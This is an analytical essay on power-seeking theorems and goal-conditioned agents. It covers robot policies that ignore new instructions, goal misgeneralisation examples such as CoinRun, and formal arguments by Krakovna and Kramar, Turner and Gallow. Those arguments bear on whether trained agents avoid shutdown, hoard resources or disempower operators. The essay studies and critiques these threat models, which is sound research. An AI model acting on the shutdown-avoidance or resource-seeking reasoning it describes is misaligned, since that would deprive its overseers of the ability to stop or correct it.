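Each simulated scene had six objects. Let $A$ contain the original target and let $B$ contain the other five. An obedient robot is 5-fold retargetable from $A$ to $B$, since naming any object in $B$ makes the arm reach for it. The tested policies usually reached for the original target regardless of the instruction, so condition 1 fails, much as it does for the stubborn chooser.

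The failure apparently did not come from the goal encoder. Jiang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal representations of the instructions in two of the policies, $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T N1.7, and could identify the newly named object almost perfectly. The instruction also had some influence on behaviour, since replacing it with a random sentence cut the success of $\pi_{0.5}$ on the Goal tasks from 98.0% to 11.7%. But the information about the new object rarely determined which object the arm went for, and Jiang and colleagues don't establish why. The same could happen with a shutdown goal, so finding "shut down" in a network's activations would not show that the network will shut down.

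The training data are a likely cause. Fang and colleagues note that demonstrators usually record only a few tasks in each scene, so the scene often predicts the task. When Fang's team removed the object that the robot had learned to pick up in a scene, average success on new instructions rose from 20% to 40%. *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit in which fewer than 2% of the instructions in robot training data were linguistically unique.

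### Unfamiliar goals treated as familiar ones

A network may respond to a new goal by doing something it already knows. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, model this as a lookup. If $g_1, g_2, \dots$ are the instructions in the training data, the policy behaves as though it had received the one whose encoding is nearest to that of $g$:

$$k(g)=\arg\min_j\;\text{distance}\big(e(g),e(g_j)\big)$$

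Researchers changed LIBERO tasks and labelled 381 attempts by $\pi_{0.5}$. The robot repeated the original task in 52% of attempts and carried out a different task from its training in 15%. A few attempts mixed familiar tasks. The robot did what the change required, or nearly did, in 27%, and its movements lacked any coherent pattern in only 4%. The researchers designed the changes to expose this tendency to fall back on trained tasks, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use.

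The lookup is an idealisation, because the robot still used its cameras. When someone moved the object the arm was wrongly pursuing, the arm followed it. To test whether an internal task representation determined the target, Chen and colleagues replaced part of the network's internal state with the corresponding part from another task. The arm then finished nearer to the other task's object in 109 of 200 attempts, compared with none of 200 when nothing was replaced. The arm never completed the other task, so the replacement redirected it without giving it a working plan.

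Which condition fails depends on what we count as a goal. If $G$ contains every instruction the robot can read, the permuted goal is in $G$ but doesn't change the choice, so condition 1 fails. If $G$ contains only the goals the network distinguishes, the permuted goal isn't in $G$, so condition 2 fails. A developer's list of supported instructions can therefore be much longer than the list of goals the agent can pursue. If shutdown commands were missing from the training data, a network of this kind would respond to one by doing the nearest familiar task, which might have nothing to do with stopping.

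New objects cause similar failures. Fang and colleagues wrote 15 tasks around objects that the models had not seen during fine-tuning. $\pi_{0.5}$ completed the requested task in 6.9% of attempts and the old training task in 69.6%.

Better data can fix much of this. Chen and colleagues added demonstrations in which the same instruction required different movements in visibly different scenes, and trained on the matching examples together. This raised average success on LIBERO tasks with swapped object positions from 36% to 59%. On a physical arm, success with objects in new positions rose from 3 of 40 attempts to 35 of 40. Training on varied data may thus make agents more retargetable, including towards goals that require power.

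### Goals that the policy can't reach

Goal-conditioned agents in mazes show a different weakness. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) is a standard benchmark with 8 types of environment and 85 datasets. An agent learns only from recorded movements, and any state can then serve as a goal. Some mazes require about 3,000 steps. Others require the agent to join parts of different recordings, because no single recording runs from the start to the goal.

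Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, used its mazes to test how much the goal encoding matters. They replaced the learned encoding with exact distances, like those in the delivery robot's table but measured from a sample of locations. In a large maze, a simulated four-legged robot reached its goals 32.2% of the time with the learned encoding and 30.0% with the exact one. They then added so much noise to the longest distances that faraway goals tended to appear in reverse order. The success rate fell by 6.4 percentage points, which was within the statistical uncertainty.

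Changing how the network received the robot's own position made a much larger difference. Extra features that made nearby positions easier to tell apart raised success from 32% to 84%. A second learning algorithm reached 82.2% in the same maze without these features. Evidently, the first algorithm's goal encoding was good enough and its failures came from elsewhere in the policy. Encoders may still matter in other cases, because the noise in this experiment was fixed for each goal, so different goals probably kept different encodings that the network could learn to use. Merging two goals' encodings would be a stronger test.

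An agent that gets lost may bring about no outcome in either $A$ or $B$. Both probabilities are then zero, and condition 1 fails because it requires $B$ to be strictly more likely. The agent can still acquire power when it fails this way. If $B$ means completing a task that needs extra computing time, an agent that buys the time and then gets stuck still has the computing time, even though it hasn't reached $B$.

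In *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Myers and Ji (2025) prove that, under some assumptions, a policy can learn from nearby goals and still reach distant ones if it chooses the same action for a distant goal as for a waypoint on the way there. The robot models that Zhou and colleagues examined were less successful at combining tasks. In one example, the robot could put a bowl on a stove and could turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when given a single instruction to do both.

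### Approximate retargetability

We can call a network approximately retargetable from $A$ to $B$, with error $d$, if it favours the same set as some n-fold retargetable agent for all but a fraction $d$ of the goals in each orbit. Suppose that the error-free agent favours $B$ over $A$ by exactly $n$ to 1, with no ties. Then $n/(n+1)$ of its goals favour $B$ and $1/(n+1)$ favour $A$. In the worst case, every error turns a goal that should favour $B$ into one that favours $A$, so the ratio is

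$$\frac{\frac{n}{n+1}-d}{\frac{1}{n+1}+d}$$

For the agent with 100 outcomes, $n=9$. If $d=0.1$, the ratio falls from 9 to $0.8/0.2=4$. It reaches 1 when $d=0.4$, and a larger $d$ could reverse the tendency. If the same errors led to ties instead, 80 goals would favour $B$ and 10 would favour $A$, for a ratio of 8. For $n=1$, any error removes the guarantee of a majority.

As $n$ grows, the ratio approaches $(1-d)/d$ but can't exceed it. Even if a perfect agent favoured survival by a million to one, an error of 1% would reduce the guaranteed ratio to about 99. Adding more outcomes therefore strengthens the guarantee only up to a limit set by the network's errors. Ties would weaken the guarantee further, since errors could turn the tied goals towards $A$ as well.

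An agent's failure rate on a benchmark can differ from $d$. Suppose a robot obeys every goal in nine runs out of ten and does something random in the tenth. It still favours the right set for every goal, so $d=0$ and it is exactly retargetable. If it instead obeys 90 of 100 goals every time and gets the other ten wrong every time, its failure rate is the same but $d=0.1$. An operator can deal with random failures by repeating the command. If a shutdown command fails at random once in ten attempts, two attempts in a row fail only 1% of the time. Repeating the command does not help if the network has merged shutdown with another goal.

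The experiments with robots suggest that many of their errors are systematic, which makes it important to know which goals they affect. Suppose that the agent with 100 outcomes gets ten goals wrong, and that each error switches it between acquiring the resource and leaving it alone:

| Goals that the agent gets wrong | Goals for which it acquires the resource | Goals for which it doesn't | Ratio |
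|---|---|---|---|
| Ten that need the resource | 80 | 20 | 4 |
| Nine that need it and one that doesn't | 82 | 18 | 4.6 |
| All ten that don't need it, including shutdown | 100 | 0 | Unlimited |

All three agents make ten errors. The last one satisfies the theorem best, but it is the unresponsive agent described earlier. An average score would not distinguish the three. OGBench, for example, reports average success over five goals for each task, so a score of 80% could mean that the agent never reaches one of the goals.

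### An agent that ignores its goal

Nobody can redirect an agent towards power if it ignores its goal, but whether such an agent is safe depends entirely on what it does by default. A policy that always shuts down is safe and, like the stubborn chooser, not retargetable, but one that always gathers resources is unsafe and satisfies the definition trivially.

DQN could not leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, which was harmless only because staying in the room did no harm. The robots defaulted to whatever people had demonstrated in a similar scene. Similarly, an agent trained on tasks that nearly all began with renting a server could learn to rent one whenever it saw the rental page, even for a goal that didn't need it.

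Jiang and colleagues' method could reveal such a default. A tester would keep the situation fixed, switch the agent's goal between one that needs the resource and one that doesn't, and check whether the behaviour changes in both directions. The tester would also need to switch the goal to shutdown in situations where the agent has usually carried on working.

### What competence requires

The robot experiments might suggest that trained agents merely repeat what they have seen. *General agents contain world models* presents a theorem that limits how far this can be true. An agent that is competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, even if nobody designed it to have one. The theorem makes the following assumptions:

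- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities don't change over time.
- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent observes the state fully, and its policy is deterministic.
- For every composite goal with up to $m$ sub-goals in sequence, where $m$ is greater than 1, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible.

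The proof gives the agent goals that it can satisfy in either of two incompatible ways. Its choice of action shows which way is more likely to succeed, and enough of these choices reveal the transition probabilities. If $P$ is the true probability of a transition and $\hat P$ is the estimate recovered from the policy, then

$$|\hat P-P|\;\leq\;\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(m-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P=0.5$, $m=50$ and $\delta=0.1$, the error is at most about 0.11. For $m=2$ the bound is about 0.75, which is uninformative because an estimate of a probability of 0.5 can't be off by more than 0.5. A second theorem shows that an agent that pursues only the immediate results of its next action needn't have learned any of these probabilities.

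This theorem doesn't conflict with the robot results, because those robots don't meet its last assumption. A policy that can't put a bowl on the stove and then turn the stove on fails at a goal with only two sub-goals. The theorem shows what a competent agent must have learned, but not that training will produce one. The proof also relies on the agent responding differently to different goals, so it wouldn't work for a policy that ignored its goal.

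The competence assumption may be stronger than necessary in practice. *General agents contain world models* also describes an experiment in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which makes the bound useless, but the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. This error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. Complete failure at one goal is therefore weak evidence that an agent knows little about its environment.

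For power-seeking, the theorem suggests that an agent that is good at many long tasks must have learned a lot about what its actions lead to, possibly including what money or computing time would let it do. The theorem doesn't show that the agent uses this knowledge to plan. The knowledge may have gaps, because an agent can perform well without learning about very unlikely transitions. If technicians hardly ever unplug the agent, it might know almost nothing about being unplugged.

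The theorem is also difficult to apply to shutdown because it assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. Environments in which shutdown is permanent, like those in the power-seeking theorems, don't meet that assumption because no action leads out of a terminal state.

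## Goals compatible with training

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than what its trainers rewarded. It differs from a failure of skill, such as a robot grabbing the wrong object or getting lost. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) attributes goal misgeneralisation to ambiguous training. Two goals can lead to the same behaviour throughout training but different behaviour elsewhere, so training may produce an agent with either goal.

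*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) starts from this ambiguity. It counts only over reward functions compatible with an agent's training, rather than over all reward functions.

### Running past the coin

The standard example is CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right and only the coin earned a reward. When they moved the coin, the agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They had apparently learned to move right. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels with a randomly placed coin, only slightly more than a baseline agent's 55.50%. The difference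 may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) gives an example closer to self-preservation. An agent earned rewards for collecting apples and could pick up shields against monsters. It trained on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always around. In episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, and so collected fewer apples. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps didn't have this problem.

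### The training-compatible goal set

Suppose an agent has learned to behave optimally on its training data under the reward function $\theta^*$. Krakovna and Kramar assume it has also learned its own reward function $\theta$, which may differ from $\theta^*$. They divide the states into $S_{\text{train}}$, which the agent visited in training, and $S_{\text{ood}}$ ("out of distribution"), which it didn't. The training-compatible goal set $G_T$ contains every reward function for which the agent's action in each state of $S_{\text{train}}$ is optimal.

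In CoinRun, $G_T$ includes reward functions that favour the coin and others that favour the end of the level. It also includes much stranger ones, such as a function that favours the coin in every training level and the nearest pit in every other level.

Each state has its own reward, so rearranging the rewards in $S_{\text{ood}}$ doesn't change any reward the agent received in training. Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the rearranged function is still in $G_T$. This follows only if the agent can't get from the training states to the states whose rewards we rearrange, a condition they don't list. Otherwise, we could move a large reward to a place just outside the training area, and it would be optimal to go there instead of doing what the agent did in training. New levels of CoinRun meet the condition, because the agent can't walk from one level into another.

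### Swapping the rewards

In the shutdown setting, the agent is in a new state $s_{\text{new}}$. One action leads with certainty to a terminal state $s_{\text{term}}$, and the other actions keep the agent running. No reward is negative. The terminal state gives its reward only once, unlike the state Off in the earlier examples, which gave a reward at every step.

A recurrent state is one that the agent can keep returning to. For a recurrent state $s_{\text{rec}}$, let $V$ be the expected discounted number of visits if the agent goes there and keeps coming back:

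$$V=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbb{1}(s_t=s_{\text{rec}})\right]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the agent is in $s_{\text{rec}}$ and 0 otherwise. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, $V$ grows without limit, so it is greater than 1 whenever $\gamma$ is high enough. The proof then goes as follows, leaving out a factor of $\gamma$ that all the returns share:

1. Suppose that shutting down is optimal under $\theta$. Its return is $r(s_{\text{term}})$, and going to $s_{\text{rec}}$ returns at least $V\,r(s_{\text{rec}})$. So $r(s_{\text{term}})\geq V\,r(s_{\text{rec}})$, and since $V>1$, the terminal state has the higher reward.
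2. Swap the two rewards. Going to $s_{\text{rec}}$ now returns at least $V\,r(s_{\text{term}})$, while shutting down returns only $r(s_{\text{rec}})$. Shutting down is no longer optimal.
3. Repeat this with each of the $n$ recurrent states for which $V>1$. Each swap moves the high reward to a different state, so no two swaps produce the same reward function.

For example, let $\gamma=0.9$, and suppose a robot can reach a charging station in one step and stay there, so $V=10$. If the reward is 5 for shutdown and 0.4 for the station, staying at the station returns 4, so the robot shuts down. If the two rewards are swapped, staying returns 50 and shutdown returns 0.4, so the robot stays.

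The agent's choice is therefore $n$-fold retargetable away from shutdown, so Turner and Tadepalli's counting theorem applies. Excluding ties, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the training-compatible goals in each orbit favour avoiding shutdown.

The discount factor determines how many states count towards $n$. If the agent reaches a state at step $k$ and stays there, then $V=\gamma^{k-1}/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.5$, $V$ is greater than 1 only for states one step away. This range increases to 22 steps with $\gamma=0.9$ and 459 steps with $\gamma=0.99$. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, every recurrent state that the agent can reach eventually counts towards $n$.

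The proportion of goals that favour shutdown can be far below the theorem's bound, because shutdown gives its reward only once. Suppose there are nine charging stations, each one step away, and all ten rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The theorem guarantees only that at most a tenth of goals favour shutdown. For a goal to do so, its reward for shutdown must be more than ten times its reward for the best station, which has a probability of one in ten billion. If shutdown gave its reward at every step, as in the model of Turner and colleagues, the probability would be exactly one in ten. The second model seems at least as reasonable, since a person who wants a machine off all night presumably values every hour that it is off.

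### What the result assumes

Krakovna and Kramar list six assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- Training draws this goal uniformly at random from $G_T$.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- Rewards are never negative.
- The discount factor is high.
- The agent can't reach any training state from the new state.

Their definitions and proof rely on several more:

- The agent's behaviour on its training data is optimal for $\theta^*$.
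- In the new state, the agent acts optimally for the goal it has learned.
- The shutdown action always works, and the terminal state gives its reward once.
- The agent can't get from the training states to the states whose rewards we swap.
- The reachable rewards aren't all zero, since every action would then tie and a swap would change nothing.

The sixth assumption implies that $s_{\text{term}}$ can't be a training state, because the agent can reach it from the new state. The theorem therefore doesn't apply if the agent ever entered that same terminal state in training.

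### From one goal to a goal mapping

Krakovna and Kramar consider an agent with a single learned goal. Their argument can be extended to goal-conditioned agents, although they don't do this themselves.

A goal-conditioned agent has a goal mapping $M$, which takes each input $g$ to the objective $M(g)$ that the agent actually pursues. For example, the developer wants $M$ to take "lab" to the reward function for being in the lab. A mapping is training-compatible if, for every goal $g$ used in training, the agent's behaviour on the data for that goal is optimal for $M(g)$. The data constrain $M(g)$ only in the states that appear with $g$, so they don't directly constrain it for an input that the agent never received.

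Training on many goals takes the agent to more states, and hindsight relabelling reuses each attempt as data for other goals, so fewer rewards can be swapped without contradicting the training data. If the data include the shutdown state for a given goal, its reward can no longer be swapped for that goal. But 100 goals and 1,000 states make 100,000 combinations, many of which training may miss, and users will also enter new goals in new states.

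Suppose an agent receives ten such inputs in an unfamiliar building with nine suitable recurrent states ($n=9$). Suppose also that training draws an objective for each input independently and that exactly 90% of the possible objectives favour avoiding shutdown. The agent avoids shutdown under all ten inputs with probability $0.9^{10}\approx0.35$, and under at least one with probability $1-0.1^{10}$, which is almost 1. If one input is an untrained shutdown command, the agent disobeys it with probability 0.9.

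Independence is implausible, however, because the same weights process every input. Inputs with similar encodings will tend to produce similar objectives, and a habit that the network learned from one task can show up in others, as with the robots that kept repeating a familiar task under new instructions. In the extreme case, all ten inputs share a single draw, and the agent avoids shutdown under all of them with probability 0.9 and under none with probability 0.1. Assuming independence therefore underestimates the chance that the agent avoids shutdown under all ten inputs. But sharing also makes testing more useful, since the agent's response to one input is evidence about the others.

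### Does the agent have a goal?

Turner argued in 2022 that a trained network need not optimise its rewards, and this also bears on the first assumption. Rewards strengthen whatever computations led to them, so a robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin may learn to grab rubbish whenever it sees some, without aiming at the reward. Krakovna and Kramar accept that the agent may not learn to optimise $\theta^*$, but their argument still requires it to have some $\theta$. If the robot has only a collection of habits, there may be no reward function to permute. Its behaviour at an unfamiliar off switch then depends on which habit the scene triggers.

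Krakovna and Kramar take their notion of a goal from *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022). A policy has an internally represented goal in this sense if it consistently chooses its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to certain favoured outcomes. The PlaNet agent comes close by design, since it predicts the results of many possible plans and estimates the reward of each. Ngo and colleagues called it an important open question how much a single network plans this way when it has no parts built for these tasks.

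The CoinRun results don't show whether the agents had a goal, because "move right" describes a habit as well as it describes a goal. Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation deliberately doesn't require an internal goal. Langosco and colleagues also found that their agent's actor, which chooses actions, had learned to go in a direction, while its critic, which estimates future reward, had learned to value a location. It is hard to say which of these would be the agent's $\theta$.

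The designers of a goal-conditioned agent give it a place for a goal. Belrose and Pope (2024) argue in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that networks are unlikely to develop a separate "goal slot" on their own, since staying able to pursue every possible goal is inefficient and a specialised network usually does better. Goal-conditioned training deliberately accepts this inefficiency. But the slot holds the operator's input, and the objective the network associates with that input could still be a collection of habits.

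### Is the draw uniform?

Belrose and Pope mainly object to the step from "most possible goals have this property" to "the trained agent will probably have it". They were criticising Joe Carlsmith's argument that training might produce AIs that scheme against people, but Krakovna and Kramar's second assumption relies on the same step.

Belrose and Pope argue that the step is unreliable by applying it to a network that learns four-digit addition from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems, and a function that fits the examples can give any answers to the rest. The share of these functions that gets even half of the other problems right is too small for ordinary software to compute. Counting would therefore lead us to expect the network to fail on new problems, but such networks do generalise.

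Goal misgeneralisation experiments are also evidence against a uniform draw. Nearly all the reward functions in CoinRun's $G_T$ would lead to bizarre behaviour in a new level, but Langosco and colleagues consistently got agents that moved right when they repeated the training from different random starting points. In another experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze and then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. Both goals were compatible with training, but the agent went for the gem 89% of the time, so its learning evidently favoured colour over shape.

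People who replied to Belrose and Pope said that the addition example should have counted settings of a network's weights. Many more settings implement a simple function than a complicated one, so such a count predicts that networks will generalise. This makes counting defensible in principle, but nobody knows how to do it for the goals of a large network. The simplest goal that fits the training data also needn't be the intended one, as with the agents that moved right.

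*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares choosing a random goal to Bertrand's paradox. If we draw a random chord of a circle, the probability that it is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on whether we choose random endpoints, a random point on a radius or a random midpoint. "Random" has no definite meaning until we specify how we draw the chord, and the same is true of a random goal. In the comments on the post, its author grants that counts are some evidence, but weaker evidence the further they are from how training works. Turner already held a harsher view by 2024, when he counted his own two papers on power-seeking among the irrelevant counting arguments.

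Krakovna and Kramar's argument could work with a weaker assumption than a uniform draw. The weighted bound for operators' requests also applies here if we replace each goal's share of requests with the probability that training produces it. A majority is then still guaranteed as long as each swapped goal is at least $1/n$ times as likely as the original. No one has measured this ratio, and it could easily be smaller than $1/n$, because a swap can turn a simple goal into an arbitrary one.

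The conclusion may be true even if counting goals doesn't support it. An agent whose goal is the coin and one whose goal is the end of the level both need to keep running. If training rewarded a task and never included shutdown, the goals a network is likely to learn will mostly concern something in the task, and shutdown would interfere with nearly all of them. Omohundro made this argument about a chess-playing robot, and it doesn't assume that goals are drawn uniformly. It does assume that the agent can foresee what shutdown would prevent, which the CoinRun agents probably couldn't do.

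### Treating means as ends

Errors in learning may also lean in a particular direction. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study reward functions that a program learns from human choices. People often choose things for what they lead to. For example, someone who dislikes vegetables may still pick them over ice cream for the sake of health. A program that takes the choice at face value will reward vegetables for their own sake. Marklund and colleagues model the learned reward $\hat r$, up to scale and a constant, as a mixture of the true reward $r$ and the long-run value $V_*$ of being in each state:

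$$\hat r=(1-\beta)\,r+\beta V_*$$

The main example has three states in a cycle. The agent spends a long time in a common state with a reward of 0, then passes through an instrumental state with a reward of −1 and reaches the goal, which has a large reward and leads back to the common state. The agent can also stay in the instrumental state indefinitely.

Suppose the goal is worth 100 and the agent takes 100 steps on average to leave the common state. Going round the cycle earns about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the learned reward function is wrong only about the instrumental state, where it gives 5 instead of −1. Under the learned reward, staying there earns 5 per step and the cycle earns about 1.03, so the agent stays. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed amount of mixing, however slight, has this effect if the goal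 is valuable enough and the common state is hard enough to leave.

Shutdown fits this pattern because an agent can enter it only once. If people want the agent to shut down, steps towards shutdown are useful as a means to that end. But an agent rewarded for those steps could keep taking them and never finish, so the rewards meant to teach it to shut down would keep it running. This case is hypothetical, but Marklund and colleagues cite a real one from *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an agent with a learned reward function climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to the key and stayed there indefinitely.

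These are errors in the reward function, whereas Krakovna and Kramar consider what an agent learns from correct rewards. Langosco and colleagues found a similar tendency when the rewards were correct. They rewarded an agent only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys. When they reversed the ratio, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. The agent that hoarded shields made much the same mistake.

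If learned goals lean towards whatever was useful in training, drawing goals uniformly could understate power-seeking. An agent whose training tasks nearly always required money might come to pursue money for its own sake, even when given a goal that doesn't need it. In the keys-and-chests example, though, spare keys gave the agent no power once it had enough for the chests. An agent that people can give new goals is more worrying if it works out what would be useful now than if it pursues what used to be useful.

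### Broader training

Thorstad accepts that goals misgeneralise but argues that, as in humans, misgeneralisations become fewer and milder as systems become more capable and train in a wider range of environments. He adds that many of the known examples involve very simple systems, and that any current language model can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake.

Some of the experiments support him. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, their agents became much better at going for it. But when they trained an agent to find cheese in one corner of a maze, they had to spread the cheese over quite a large area before the agent stopped using its location as a guide. Larger systems can make similar mistakes. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples in which it had to request two unknown values before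 working out a sum. When they then gave it 6 + 2, it responded with a question about the value of 6. Gopher's size alone didn't prevent this mistake, though it is an old model and current ones would hardly make it.

A few informative examples may not be enough to rule out an unintended goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) considers a mouse that should look for cheese but could learn to go to the corner where the cheese usually is. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the two goals call for different behaviour in only a fraction $\alpha$ of training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner then falls short of the best average return by at most $\alpha$. If training accepts any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best return and $\alpha\leq\varepsilon$, it accepts this one. The mouse's behaviour is optimal for reaching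 the corner but not for finding the cheese, so imperfect training can remove the intended goal from $G_T$.

One remedy for goal misgeneralisation is to have an adversary choose training levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. An agent that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best result against such an adversary provably also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on any mixture of the available levels. In grid-world experiments, existing methods of this kind misgeneralised less than standard training, though they sometimes still failed. The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can choose, and it requires correct rewards in all of them. To prevent shutdown avoidance this way, developers would have to include off switches in many different situations and reward the agent correctly for how it responds.

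Broader training also makes an agent less likely to end up somewhere completely new, which is the situation Krakovna and Kramar's sixth assumption requires. In their model, though, broader training doesn't affect what happens once the agent is there. The bound of $n/(n+1)$ depends on how many recurrent states the new place contains, not on how many other places the agent has seen, because every state has its own reward. Training in a thousand buildings therefore provides no information about the rewards in the next one.

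Real networks reuse learned features in new situations. A network that has learned to value coins in a thousand levels will probably value them in the next, and we can't swap the reward for that coin with the reward for a pit without also changing what the network does in training. By the same reasoning, a network that has learned to comply with off switches in many buildings will probably comply in a new one. But unwanted behavior can also carry over. An agent that has learned to finish every task before stopping will probably try to do the same in the new building.

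## From keeping options open to acquiring resources

An agent that won't stop until its task is done avoids shutdown, but it may have no use for money or for control over the people in the building. Arguments about power-seeking often move between these behaviours as though one theorem covered them all. The 2021 paper by Turner and colleagues treats them very differently:

| Conclusion about most goals | Example | Status in the 2021 paper |
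|---|---|---|
| The agent avoids a terminal state | Pac-Man keeps away from the ghosts | Theorem |
| The agent keeps options open | A robot picks the door that leads to two rooms over the door that leads to one | Theorem |
| The agent acquires resources | A robot rents extra servers | Conjecture |
| The agent gains power over people | A robot locks out its operators | Open question |

Turner and colleagues argue that agents maximising average reward would, if physically able, generally stop us from deactivating them. They extrapolate that, when $\gamma$ is close to 1, "optimal policies tend to seek power by accumulating resources", at the expense of any other agents. However, they don't yet formally understand whether or when policies that seek POWER tend to disempower others.

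Thorstad calls this kind of gap "premise shifting." The argument that AI could disempower humanity needs a premise about agents pursuing power to a catastrophic degree. The theorems instead support the premise that an agent with such aims would resist being switched off, which matters only later in the argument, as a reply to people who think we could simply shut the agent down. Thorstad's objection is fair, although an agent that nobody can switch off is a problem whatever its other goals are.

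### Avoiding shutdown

Even the conclusion about shutdown depends on what else the agent could do. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires we know nothing about. Each way the world could turn out has a number for how well it satisfies the agent, and chance determines these numbers under three conditions:

- Every world has the same expected number.
- A number is as likely to exceed that average by a given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount.
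- Learning the numbers for some worlds tells us nothing about the others.

In a one-off choice between any two options, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either one. This holds even if one option is shutdown and the other is an extra hour of operation with nothing further to decide. Gallow concludes that we shouldn't think such an agent more likely than not to promote its own survival.

This is consistent with the theorems about shutdown, which compare one terminal state with everything the agent could do instead. Gallow finds a similar tendency in such cases. Suppose each day the agent can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. With five prizes whose values are independent and follow the same distribution, an agent that plans ahead takes the first prize only if it is the best of the five, which has a one-in-five chance.

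But a bias towards having more choices can lead an agent to risk its survival. In another of Gallow's examples, the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game with the agent alive, or play Russian roulette, which kills it one time in six and otherwise offers the same choice again. If the game can last ten rounds, there are eleven possible plans, and ten of them begin with pulling the trigger. An agent that commits to a plan at the start, and is equally likely to choose any of them, will probably play Russian roulette.

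*The Veto Variable* offers a reply to Gallow that doesn't involve a distribution over desires. If a goal requires the agent to keep running for some time, then shutting down sooner sets that goal back, however common or rare such goals are. The paper has a single author and relies in places on quantities it stipulates without measuring, but this argument uses none of them and is easy to check. The claim is true almost by definition, so it is safe but not very informative. It gives the direction of the incentive but not its size, as the paper concedes, so it doesn't show that an agent will resist shutdown.

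To apply this to a goal-conditioned agent, an engineer needs to know how many of the accepted goals require the agent to keep running. In the example with 100 outcomes, 99 do. The engineer also needs to know whether the agent can affect when it shuts down. A robot whose off switch is in a locked building across the street may have an incentive to avoid shutdown but no way to act on it.

### Keeping options open

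The theorems about options don't imply that an agent values options for their own sake. During any one delivery, a robot has no use for the rooms it isn't going to. A goal-conditioned agent therefore tends to enter the larger region only if enough of its accepted goals have targets there.

Options can matter within a single run if the agent is uncertain about its surroundings. Suppose the lab has two doors, and each is locked 20% of the time, independently of the other. A lift takes the robot to one door, which gives it an 80% chance of getting in. A corridor leads past both doors, which raises the chance to 96%. The corridor is therefore better for getting into the lab, whatever the robot's other goals are.

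Gallow finds that randomly drawn desires also favour leaving less to chance. If the values of worlds are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, then the expected utility of an option $A$ has the standard deviation

$$\sigma\sqrt{\sum_w P_A(w)^2}$$

where $P_A(w)$ is the probability that $A$ leads to world $w$. An option with a certain result has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and an option with four equally likely results has $\sigma/2$. The certain option is more likely to be the best of several, and also more likely to be the worst. The effect can be modest. In Gallow's illustration with three options, the agent chooses them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

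Agents with random desires also tend to preserve those desires. Suppose an agent can keep its desires and later choose between $a$ and $b$, or adopt new desires that will make it choose $a$. Keeping its desires lets it choose the better of two results instead of being limited to one. If the values of the three possible results are independent draws from the same distribution, the agent keeps its desires two times out of three. Gallow finds no general bias towards resources, technology or better reasoning, though the bias towards more choices could favour any of them in a particular case.

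These results depend on drawing each world's value separately. Gallow also lets the agent care about how it reaches a result, so reaching the lab with rented servers and reaching it without them are different worlds with unrelated values. But a goal input such as "be in the lab" gives both worlds the same reward. An agent with that goal has no preference about renting servers in itself, so it rents them if they improve its chances enough to justify the delay.

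Gallow, discussing the draft *Instrumental Convergence?*, asks critics which distribution over desires they would use instead. That is hard to answer for an agent whose desires are unknown, but for a goal-conditioned agent already in use, a good answer is the distribution of goals it is given in deployment.

### Dreamland and the choice of states

Counting goals also requires deciding which differences between states matter. Most reward functions favour entering Dreamland, Thorstad's large sealed network of harmless states, only because each of those states counts separately. If agents would enter it, developers could remove the threat they pose by teaching them about Dreamland.

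Suppose an agent can stay forever in any of 3 ordinary states or 27 Dreamland states. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same uniform distribution, the state with the highest reward is in Dreamland 90% of the time. If we merge the Dreamland states into one, that probability falls to 25%, even though the agent and its environment are the same.

A similar trick would prove a version of the resource conjecture. Suppose a robot can stay forever in any of three rooms, holding between zero and nine coins. Of the 30 combinations of room and coin count, 27 include at least one coin, so Theorem 6.13 implies that most reward functions favour ending up with at least one coin. But the calculation would be the same for any object the robot could collect, whether or not it was useful.

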